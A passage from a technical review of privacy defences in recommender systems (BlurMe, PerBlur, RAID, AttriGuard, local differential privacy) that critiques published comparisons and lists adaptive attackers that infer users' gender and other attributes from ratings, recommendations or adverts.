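Slokom and colleagues dispute RAP's apparent win on both measures, which would make matching the settings unnecessary if it held. BlurMe's precision was 24% to 32% below the undefended system's in Beigi and colleagues' comparison, but in the 2012 study and in Slokom and colleagues' own tests, it kept recommendations close to their original quality. Slokom and colleagues point out that Beigi and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy, and suggest that they may not have adapted BlurMe to their threat model. BlurMe hides gender from someone who obtains the altered matrix, while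 RAP's attacker sees a list of rated and recommended films.

The threat models differ, and this could affect the attack scores. The RAP paper does not make clear whether the attacker saw BlurMe's dummy films or only the real ones. But a different attacker cannot by itself lower the precision of the recommendations, which depends on the training data and the recommender.

The choice of recommender is a more direct explanation. BlurMe and LDP-SH ran with matrix factorisation, while the undefended score comes from RAP's own neural network with the simulated attacker switched off. The paper gives no score for matrix factorisation without a defence. With 35 films, BlurMe barely reduced precision if that score was 0.12, but reduced it by a quarter if the score was 0.156. The paper also omits the number of dummy films and the ε for LDP-SH. The comparison is therefore unfair to BlurMe, as the objection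 claims, although the threat model is probably not the main reason. Even in a fair test, BlurMe might not have beaten RAP.

The attack score for the undefended system was exactly 0.7662 in all three versions of the test, although the attacker should have seen a different list each time. Beigi and colleagues may have measured this score only once, perhaps on full profiles. If they did use full profiles, part of the apparent protection comes from removing 35 or more real films from each profile rather than from the defences.

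The paper also uses micro-AUC, which in its usual form pools the scores for all attribute values. In that form, an attacker who ignores the film data and gives every user the same 71% probability of being a man would score about 0.71, not 0.5. The attacks on all three defended systems score lower than that. If the paper uses the usual form, its gender results cannot be used to rank the defences, because an attacker could do better against each of them by ignoring the film data.

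### RAID: a comparison from 2025

Feng and colleagues compared defences for trained embeddings. Their own method, RAID, first trains a recommender normally and then adds a second goal of moving the embeddings of men and women towards a common distribution. It moves the larger group less than the smaller one to limit the damage to recommendations. It also keeps the common distribution from becoming too compact, because users with nearly identical embeddings would get similar recommendations.

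The paper tests three alternatives. Attribute unlearning also brings the groups closer together, but it does so after training and without the original data. Adversarial training works much as it does in RAP. The third, labelled "DP", adds noise to the finished embeddings. This is not local differential privacy, because the service has already trained on everyone's true profile by then. The paper gives neither an ε nor the amount of noise, so the strength of any guarantee is unknown.

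The table shows results for inferring gender on MovieLens-1M with three recommenders. DMF is matrix factorisation that uses neural networks, and LightGCN is the graph-based model used in the federated tests. Each cell gives the attacker's balanced accuracy, then NDCG@10.

| Defence | DMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9%, 0.052 | 74.9%, 0.054 | 70.2%, 0.050 |
| Noise on embeddings ("DP") | 44.3%, 0.024 | 73.4%, 0.007 | 42.9%, 0.022 |
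| Attribute unlearning | 49.1%, 0.051 | 50.0%, 0.042 | 50.2%, 0.041 |
| Adversarial training | 61.1%, 0.049 | 51.8%, 0.047 | 59.8%, 0.043 |
| RAID | 50.0%, 0.046 | 50.0%, 0.047 | 50.0%, 0.044 |

On NCF, noise on the embeddings gave less protection and lower accuracy than every other defence, so it can be ranked last without first matching the defences on either measure. The results were very different on the other two recommenders, where noise weakened the attacker considerably but roughly halved NDCG@10.

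Feng and colleagues tuned each defence for the best protection it could give and then compared the recommendations. Attacker success therefore differed between defences, with adversarial training at a different level from the rest. But unlearning and RAID both left the attacker within a percentage point of 50% on all three recommenders, so their losses are comparable. RAID lost 12% of NDCG@10 on DMF, 13% on NCF and 12% on LightGCN, while unlearning lost 2%, 22% and 18%. RAID lost less accuracy on NCF and LightGCN, and unlearning lost much less on DMF, although the paper describes RAID's performance as optimal across every data set and model.

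In one further experiment, the researchers did match the protection, adjusting unlearning, adversarial training and RAID until they protected users about equally well. They applied each defence to NCF on MovieLens-100K, both during training and afterwards. Applying the defences during training rather than afterwards raised NDCG@10 from 0.0830 to 0.0835 for unlearning, from 0.072 to 0.074 for adversarial training and from 0.081 to 0.085 for RAID. Feng and colleagues call the advantage significant, but it is much smaller than the differences in their main results, so access to the training data explains little of why some defences did so much better there.

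### When a score below 50% is not the best score

With noise on the embeddings, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 44.3% on DMF and 42.9% on LightGCN. Gender has only two values in these data, so an attacker could reverse every answer, as with BlurMe, and reach about 56% and 57%. By this measure, the noise protected users less well than unlearning or RAID, although these would be the most private results in the table if lower accuracy were always better, as the paper assumes.

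With 6,040 users, chance alone would rarely move a score more than two points from 50%. Even so, these low scores are less clear evidence of a leak than BlurMe's, which came from a classifier trained on unaltered profiles. In the RAID study, the attacker trained on the noisy embeddings themselves and should have learned how they relate to the attribute. A score well below 50% may therefore reflect how the researchers happened to split the users, so an evaluator would have to test the reversed rule on new users before trusting it. The rule can't be reversed so simply for attributes with more than two values, because ruling out one city still leaves 24 others.

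The same correction changes another ranking in the paper. Feng and colleagues attacked each defence on MovieLens-1M with 12 classifiers, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks of different depths, but do not name the recommender. For gender, they mark the lowest score as the best in most comparisons, which usually favours RAID. For each defence, the table shows the score furthest from 50% and, if that score is below 50%, the score an attacker would get by reversing the predictions.

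| Defence | Score furthest from 50% | Accuracy after any reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on embeddings | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| RAID | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| Attribute unlearning | 44.4% | 55.6% |

By this reading, unlearning protected gender better than RAID did. Both were clearly ahead of the other two.

F1 scores can mislead in a similar way. The attacker's balanced accuracy was about 50% against both RAID on all three recommenders and unlearning on DMF, but the F1 was 0.267 for RAID and 0.487 for unlearning, which makes RAID look far better. The lower F1 probably means that the classifier gave whole groups of test users the same answer, which is no more private than if it had guessed at random.

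### A checklist for published comparisons

1. **The attacker's view.** Every defence should face attackers who see the same kind of data and learn from the same labelled users.
2. **The attack without a defence.** It should clearly beat the base rate under the measure the paper uses. Otherwise there is nothing to protect against.
3. **The strongest attacker.** The comparison should use several classifiers and count the most successful one at each setting. For an attribute with two values, success means distance from chance in either direction.
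4. **What each defence knows.** Some need the true attribute, other users' data or a trusted server, and not every user can supply these.
5. **The recommender.** Each defence needs an undefended score from the same recommender, tuned with the same care.
6. **Who is protected.** The paper should state what share of users it altered and report the loss for those users separately, as well as for men, women and any smaller groups.
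7. **The test items.** They should be real choices that no defence has touched, ranked against the same competitors.
8. **The settings.** The comparison should cover several settings for each defence and read the loss at equal attacker success, with the variation between repeated runs.
9. **The noise.** For differential privacy, the paper should give ε, say what it covers and state whether the server corrects for the noise.

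### BlurMe against PerBlur: a worked comparison

Suppose a film service must choose between BlurMe and PerBlur without removal before publishing its matrix. The MovieLens-1M results from Slokom and colleagues meet most of the checklist. The attacker holds the altered matrix and has trained on unaltered profiles. Without a defence, logistic regression reaches an AUC of 0.87. Both defences use the true gender and alter every user, and the recommenders share test items and competitors.

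The comparison's weak point is that the paper reports the attacker's AUC at four settings but NDCG@10 only at 5%, where it fell 6.0% with BlurMe and rose 0.2% with PerBlur.

| Share of films added | AUC with BlurMe | AUC with PerBlur |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

With 5% additions, BlurMe's AUC is close to chance and PerBlur's is not, so part of PerBlur's advantage in accuracy comes from giving less protection. The two can be compared at an AUC of 0.59, which linear interpolation between BlurMe's AUCs at 2% and 5% gives at about 3.4% additions. If BlurMe's loss in NDCG@10 grows in proportion to the number of dummy films, it would be about 4% at that point, and PerBlur's advantage would shrink from six percentage points to four.

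Results for a second attacker, a support vector machine, support this. At the same two settings, its AUC would be about 0.55 against BlurMe and 0.52 against PerBlur. The Flixster results also support this, and they require no estimate from a line. The paper gives both 2% and 5% as the amount added for BlurMe on that data set, which would give an AUC of 0.59 or 0.41, respectively. Both are 0.09 away from chance, close to the 0.07 for PerBlur at 10%. BlurMe reduced NDCG@10 by 6.4% and PerBlur by 3.5%.

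To reach an AUC of 0.5 on MovieLens, BlurMe needs about 4.7% additions and would lose between 5% and 6% of NDCG@10. PerBlur would need roughly 8%, but this figure is uncertain because PerBlur's AUC at 10% varied by 0.09 between the ten test groups. The paper does not report NDCG@10 for any setting above 5%, so the loss at 8% is unknown. PerBlur is the better choice if an AUC of 0.59 is low enough. For stronger protection, the service would have to run PerBlur with about 8% additions and measure the loss before choosing.

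## Attackers who adapt, pool data or look at other outputs

In the comparison of BlurMe and PerBlur, the attacker trained a classifier on unaltered profiles and did not react to the defence. Slokom and colleagues designed PerBlur against this attacker. An attacker who knows about the defence can retrain the classifier, delete likely dummy items or compare several versions of a profile. Other attackers can ignore the profile and study what the recommender produces from it.

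### Training on altered profiles

To retrain, an attacker needs altered profiles of people whose gender they know. If the defence is public, the attacker can make these by running it on the profiles of people who disclose their gender, without needing labels for people who hide theirs.

Escobedo and colleagues tested an attacker with this kind of training data in 2024. They altered the data first and then split the users into five groups, so the neural network learned from the altered profiles of four groups and was tested on the fifth. These are its results on MovieLens-1M:

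| Change to profiles | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.8% |
| PerBlur, additions only | 61.6% |
| PerBlur with removal | 66.0% |
| Up to 5% counter-stereotypical films, drawn at random | 73.6% |
| Up to 10% counter-stereotypical films, drawn at random | 83.3% |
| 10% counter-stereotypical films, always the highest-scoring | 87.5% |

Adding more items and dropping the random draw both made the leak worse. The last figure is higher than the 80% or so that logistic regression reaches on unaltered MovieLens profiles, so these users would have been safer without the defence.

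The cause is a rule that adds "female" films only to men's profiles and "male" films only to women's. A classifier trained on unaltered data counts each dummy film as evidence for the wrong gender, as the defender intends. A classifier trained on altered data learns that certain "female" films occur mostly in men's profiles and counts them as evidence for the right gender.

PerBlur's additions did not make the leak worse, perhaps because they differ from user to user. But they gave no protection either, although they had in the original experiments. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2024 attacker was weak even on unaltered data and the researchers had to write part of the PerBlur code themselves. Even so, neither result gives a defender reason to rely on PerBlur against an attacker who retrains.

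The Last.fm result is poor evidence that adding counter-stereotypical music tracks is safe. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 55.0% before the additions to 55.3% after, but the 55.3% is identical in eight settings that vary the amount added, the random draw and whether the method also removes items. Each of the three recommenders also has the same NDCG@10 in all eight settings, to four decimal places. Different training data would be unlikely to produce such a match, so the program may have used the same data each time.

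Retraining did not help attackers against AttriGuard. A network trained on altered profiles did about as well as an ordinary one. AttriGuard chooses its changes without using the user's true city, so it can put ratings that suggest Chicago in the profile of someone from any city. Those ratings therefore do not become a reliable sign of where a user lives.

### Retraining against local noise

Local differential privacy (LDP) already allows for an attacker who retrains. If ε covers the whole profile, the attacker's balanced accuracy cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), whatever the training method. But most LDP recommenders set ε per film, which makes the formal limit too loose to be useful. Protection then has to be measured, and it matters a great deal whether the attacker used in the test has retrained.

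Suppose that 40% of men and 10% of women have watched each of 20 films, independently. On true profiles, the best rule labels anyone with at least five of the films as male. At ε = 1 per film, false entries raise the average number of these films in a woman's report from 2 to 6.3, so the old rule labels most women as men. An attacker who trains on randomised reports learns to require eight films instead.

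| Data and rule | Men right | Women right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True profiles, at least 5 films | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Reports at ε = 1, at least 5 films | 98% | 20% | 59% |
| Reports at ε = 1, at least 8 films | 76% | 72% | 74% |

The flip probabilities are public, so an attacker can add the same kind of noise to profiles and train on the result. Testing only against an attacker trained on unaltered profiles would therefore greatly overstate how much protection the noise gives. Jia and Gong's comparison and the RAP study both tested LDP-SH this way, so both may have overstated how well it protects users.

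### Deleting the likely dummies

An attacker who can recognise dummy items can delete them and use the original classifier. BlurMe's additions were visible in a bar chart, and low-rank denoising removes ratings that fit no common pattern. Chen, Boreli and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* that it is easier to use the defence program like any other user and note which items it suggests. If the suggestions change over time, the attacker can watch for sudden additions that contradict what a profile indicated before.

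PerBlur has a serious weakness because it takes all its dummy films from two lists of 50. An attacker who deletes those 100 films from every profile also deletes every dummy. This removes some real evidence too, but in Strucks's thesis, removing the 76 most revealing films hardly weakened the attack. If PerBlur's lists behave similarly, deleting them would restore almost all of the attack's original strength. The version of PerBlur that also removes real films would protect users somewhat better, because the attacker cannot put those films back.

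Randomised response has no such list, because the device flips every entry with the same probability. The attacker can still judge which reported films are likely to be genuine. At ε = 1, a report of a film that half of all users have watched is true 73% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a film watched by ten of 6,040 users. A classifier trained on reports already uses this difference, so the attacker would gain little by deleting the doubtful films separately.

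### When many users follow the same rule

An attacker who never simulates the defence may still learn it by accident, if enough people in the training data use it. Chen and colleagues measured this using the films, music and other interests listed in about 1.9 million public Facebook profiles. Their defence ranks items by the chi-square statistic for gender and picks dummy items associated with the opposite gender. Each participant changed half of the items in their profile. The attacker retrained on current data and knew the gender of the users in the training set.

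When a single user altered their profile, the attacker inferred gender with 45% accuracy. Accuracy on altered profiles rose to 75% when 10% of users altered theirs, and to 85% when 20% did. On unaltered profiles, the study's three classifiers had inferred gender from films with 77% to 84% accuracy. At 20% participation, users who altered their profiles were therefore about as exposed as before, despite having changed half of their profiles.

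The researchers traced the reversal to the dummy items. They followed the ten items most strongly associated with women. At first, most people who listed these items were women, but once 10% of users had altered their profiles, most of those listing them were men.

This can happen quickly. Suppose 5% of women and 1% of men list a film, so that it indicates women by five to one. If 10% of men add it as a dummy, about 11% of men list it and it indicates men by about two to one. It starts to indicate men once more than about 4% of them add it. For a popular film that 40% of women and 10% of men list, this happens only when more than a third of men add it, so popular dummy items keep working for longer.

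Removing items also became less effective as more people did it, but the attacker gained less than with additions or replacements. This is probably because removal doesn't turn a film into evidence for the opposite gender. If 40% of men and 10% of women list a film and a fifth of those men delete it, 32% of men still list it. The film still suggests that a user is male, though less strongly, and the attacker can adapt only by relying more on the evidence that remains. This fits the 2024 MovieLens results, where removing stereotypical films protected users against a retrained attacker and adding counter-stereotypical ones did not.

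People who did not take part became harder to classify as more people did, because the altered profiles added noise to the attacker's training data. The participants therefore bore the drawbacks of altering their profiles, while others shared the benefit.

One of the two remedies Chen and colleagues tried was to choose dummy items at random from the opposite gender's side. This did not help, as the results were similar to those of the fixed ranking. This makes sense because every dummy still comes from the opposite side, and each of those items slowly gains users of the wrong gender.

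The second remedy was to recalculate the ranking from current data. Newcomers who used an updated ranking were well protected even when many others had used the old one, but the early users remained exposed. In a more realistic test, users joined in groups of 1%, and each group used the latest ranking. The attacker's accuracy rose until about 20% of users had joined and then levelled off, for both early users and newcomers. The researchers conclude that the gain in protection is significant only while a small share of users takes part, and that lasting protection may require users to coordinate.

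Users' preferences make coordination harder. In a survey with 158 valid responses, people preferred adding popular and well-rated films, and 12 of the 65 who commented would add only items that matched the image they wanted to present. The researchers therefore limited the dummy items to 69 films that were both popular and highly rated, and protection stayed close to that of the full ranking. They did not report what happens when many users adopt this version. Popular films should resist reversal for longer, but an attacker could easily delete a list of only 69 films.

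Local noise does not have this problem, because each device flips entries with the same probabilities whatever other people do. A new participant therefore does not turn anyone else's false entries into evidence. More participants also improve the recommendations.

### Repeated reports

The weakness of local noise is repetition. The privacy guarantee that Pinzón and colleagues analyse assumes one report per user. If a device randomises the same entry afresh each time, an attacker can collect the reports and take the most common answer. This table shows how often that answer is right:

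| Reports of the same entry | ε = 0.1 per report | ε = 1 per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 87.6% |
| 12 | 56.7% | 95.2% |
| 25 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 365 | 83.0% | Almost 100% |

With monthly uploads at ε = 1, the attacker infers about 95% of entries correctly after a year. After 25 uploads, the reconstructed profile of an average MovieLens user would contain 164 of about 165 real films and only 22 false ones, as many as a single report at ε = 5 would produce. Daily uploads would reach this point in less than a month.

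A fixed report, which repeats the same noisy answers, prevents this only while the profile stays the same. When the user watches a new film, the device draws a new answer for it, which at ε = 1 differs from the old one 61% of the time. The answers for all other films stay fixed, so an attacker who sees an answer change knows for certain that the user has watched that film.

A device can make the change harder to detect by adding fresh noise to the fixed answers, but the attacker can average out this second layer over time, so it only delays the discovery. The fixed noise also has to be the same on all of a user's devices. If a phone and a television each draw their own, the attacker again has two independent reports. A fixed report with thousands of random answers is also effectively unique to the user, so two companies that receive the same one can link their records.

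Dummy items can similarly be kept fixed or redrawn for each upload. If a program draws 17 dummy films at random from 1,000 candidates for each upload, two versions of the same profile will share only 0.3 dummy films on average, so almost every film they share is genuine. Drawing the dummies once and keeping them prevents this comparison from exposing them. If everyone receives the same ones, however, the attacker can learn them by retraining. The safest option is to draw a random set for each user and keep it, as long as the user's true gender does not determine which films go into it.

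### Inferring attributes from recommendation lists

Some attackers see a user's recommendations but never the profile. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies what such an attacker can learn from a user's top 20 recommendations, which people may share online or leave visible on a screen. In the strongest attack, the attacker also has the viewing histories of some other users. The attacker trains several recommenders on these histories, keeps the one whose lists are most like the service's, and extends the target's list from 20 to 50 films by adding similar ones. A classifier then learns how much weight to give each film.

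The table shows the best accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens-1M at each level of attacker knowledge. The columns give the share of users whose gender the attacker knows. In the last row, the attacker also has those users' histories.

| What the attacker has besides the lists | 10% of users | 90% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| The service's item embeddings | 73.3% | 73.8% |
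| Film titles, converted to embeddings by a language model | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Titles and other users' histories | 75.2% | 76.4% |

Always answering "male" would be right for 71.7% of users. An outsider who has only the lists is no more accurate than that, while the strongest attack, which uses the data of 90% of users, is more accurate by 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy alone may understate the leak, though, because the strongest attack also had an F1 score of 0.67. If that score is an average over both genders, always answering "male" would score only 0.42, so the attack must be identifying many of the women.

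Zhang and Liu tested two defences that neither change profiles nor use LDP. A recommender designed to keep personal attributes out of its embeddings lowered the strongest attack's accuracy from 76.4% to 73.9%. Replacing some of the recommended films with others of the same category lowered attack accuracy only from 75.2% to 74.9%. Genre preferences differ by gender, so swapping one action film for another leaves much of the evidence of a user's gender in place.

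How LDP affects this attack depends on where the recommendations are computed. If a server computes them from a randomised report, the limit on what the report reveals also applies to the recommendations. In DPLCF, the device scores items using the user's true history. The guarantee covers only what the device uploads, so anyone who sees the recommendations on its screen sees the effect of that history.

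### Mixing random items into the list

A service can also leave the profile alone and alter only the recommendations. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested this with a recommender based on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "this user watched this film". The recommender learns an embedding for each user, film and type of link, and predicts missing links. The attacker trains a smaller model of the same kind and uses a user's recommended films to predict the link to a gender. These are the results for lists of five films on data from Yahoo's film service:

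| Recommended films | Random films | Attacker's accuracy | Quality of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 70% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | 61% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 5 | 52% | 0.32 |

Quality is the sum of the recommender's own scores for the films, relative to the original list. Even a fully random list scores 0.32, so the loss is larger than it looks. With four random films, the list keeps only 22% of its advantage over a random one, while the attacker keeps half of their advantage. On MovieLens-100K, the corresponding figures are about 22% and 40%, though they varied more between runs.

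With shuffling, the program picked two films at random from the top ten instead of always taking the top two. When it also added three random films, the attacker's accuracy was 60% and quality was 0.58. This gave slightly more protection than one recommended film and four random ones, with a much smaller loss of quality.

Hayder compares the attack with a coin toss, but its best accuracy on MovieLens-100K was 71%, which is no better than always answering "male". The study does not report results for an attacker who trains on altered lists. Such an attacker might also collect lists over several days. If the service draws new random films each time, the films that recur are the real recommendations.

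### Item embeddings and re-identification

Services increasingly represent items by embeddings that a language model computes from their descriptions, and may share these with partners, believing nobody can read them. Beková and Alves (2026) show in *Encoded but Exposed* that an attacker can often identify the item an embedding represents by computing embeddings of public titles or descriptions with the same language model and looking for the closest match. They score the attack by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct item, so a score of 1 means that the correct item always comes first.

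With 1,000 films and embeddings of plot descriptions, an attacker who had only the titles scored between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the language model. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions to leave out names and other identifying details. This lowered that attacker's score to between 0.12 and 0.17, but an attacker with descriptions from another source still scored between 0.43 and 0.51. The rewriting also made the recommender's rating predictions worse.

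This attack can be a first step towards inferring private attributes, though it does not infer them itself. A partner who receives user histories with coded items cannot tell which films are "male" or "female" until they break the codes. Beková and Alves also used the matches to find a known person in the data from a few of that person's ratings, which would expose the rest of the person's history. For each known rating, the attacker looks in every profile for the most similar film with the same rating, then adds up the similarities for each profile.

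They did not test dummy items or LDP. Under the formula, adding films to the target's profile can never lower the target's score, because the real films are still there to match. Dummy films could help only if other people's happened to resemble the target's real ones. Removing films, or flipping entries across the whole catalogue, would disturb the match directly.

### Profiling people from their adverts

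The attacks described so far train on users whose attributes are known. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) needed no such data in *When Ads Become Profiles*. They used a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to guess facts about 891 Australian Facebook users from roughly 435,000 adverts the site showed them between 2021 and 2023. The model described each advert in words, drew conclusions from each browsing session, then combined these into a profile of the user. A browser extension collected the adverts with the volunteers' consent, but the researchers warn that a malicious extension, such as a fake coupon finder, could do the same in secret.

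They compare the model with guesses based on the Australian census, but their volunteers differ from the general population. Always choosing the most common answer among the volunteers is a stricter baseline. The table uses the version of the model that received a short note on the Australian context.

| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Commonest answer in the sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
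| Gender | 76.4% | 63.5% | +12.9 points |
| Age group | 40.8% | 20.8% | +20.0 points |
| Employment | 62.5% | 56.7% | +5.8 points |
| Preferred party | 41.6% | 37.1% | +4.5 points |
| Education | 44.4% | 42.0% | +2.4 points |
| Income bracket | 9.0% | 16.5% | −7.5 points |

The adverts revealed a lot about gender and age, but much less about party or education. The result for party looks far stronger in the paper because the census-style baseline always guesses a party that only 3% of the volunteers preferred.

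Newer models needed less data. In a test on 100 single sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred gender correctly in 60% of cases, GPT-5 in 76% and six human judges in 74% on average. The language models cost less than a two-hundredth as much as people.

Chen and colleagues did not test a defence. Dummy films or a randomised viewing history would probably help little here, because an advertising platform also uses clicks, stated facts and other data that these defences do not change. An LDP guarantee would cover the adverts only if the platform chose them from randomised reports alone.

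### The minimum set of attackers

Evaluators should test a defence against at least the six attackers below. For each one, they should try several classifiers and compare the best with the base rate, using balanced accuracy or AUC.

| Attacker | Test for dummy items | Test for local noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unaltered profiles | Reverse the predictions if they fall below chance | Treat the result as the least an attacker can achieve |
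| Trained on altered data | Run the defence on every training profile | Train on randomised reports |
| Cleans the data first | Delete all candidate dummies, and try low-rank denoising | Use the known flip probabilities to judge each entry |
| Learns from a growing crowd | Alter 1%, 10%, 20% and then all of the users | Check that more training reports do not help the attacker much |
| Collects several versions | Compare uploads as the profile grows | Combine fresh reports, and look for changes in fixed ones |
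| Sees only the results | Attack the embeddings and the recommendation lists | Do the same, including lists that a device computes from the true profile |

Among the defences that change profiles, AttriGuard has come closest to passing such a test. Jia and Gong tested it against ordinary, retrained and denoising attackers, but they protected only one attribute, published each profile once and did not attack the recommendations. PerBlur's designers tested it against only the first attacker in the table, and its additions showed no benefit in the later test with retraining.
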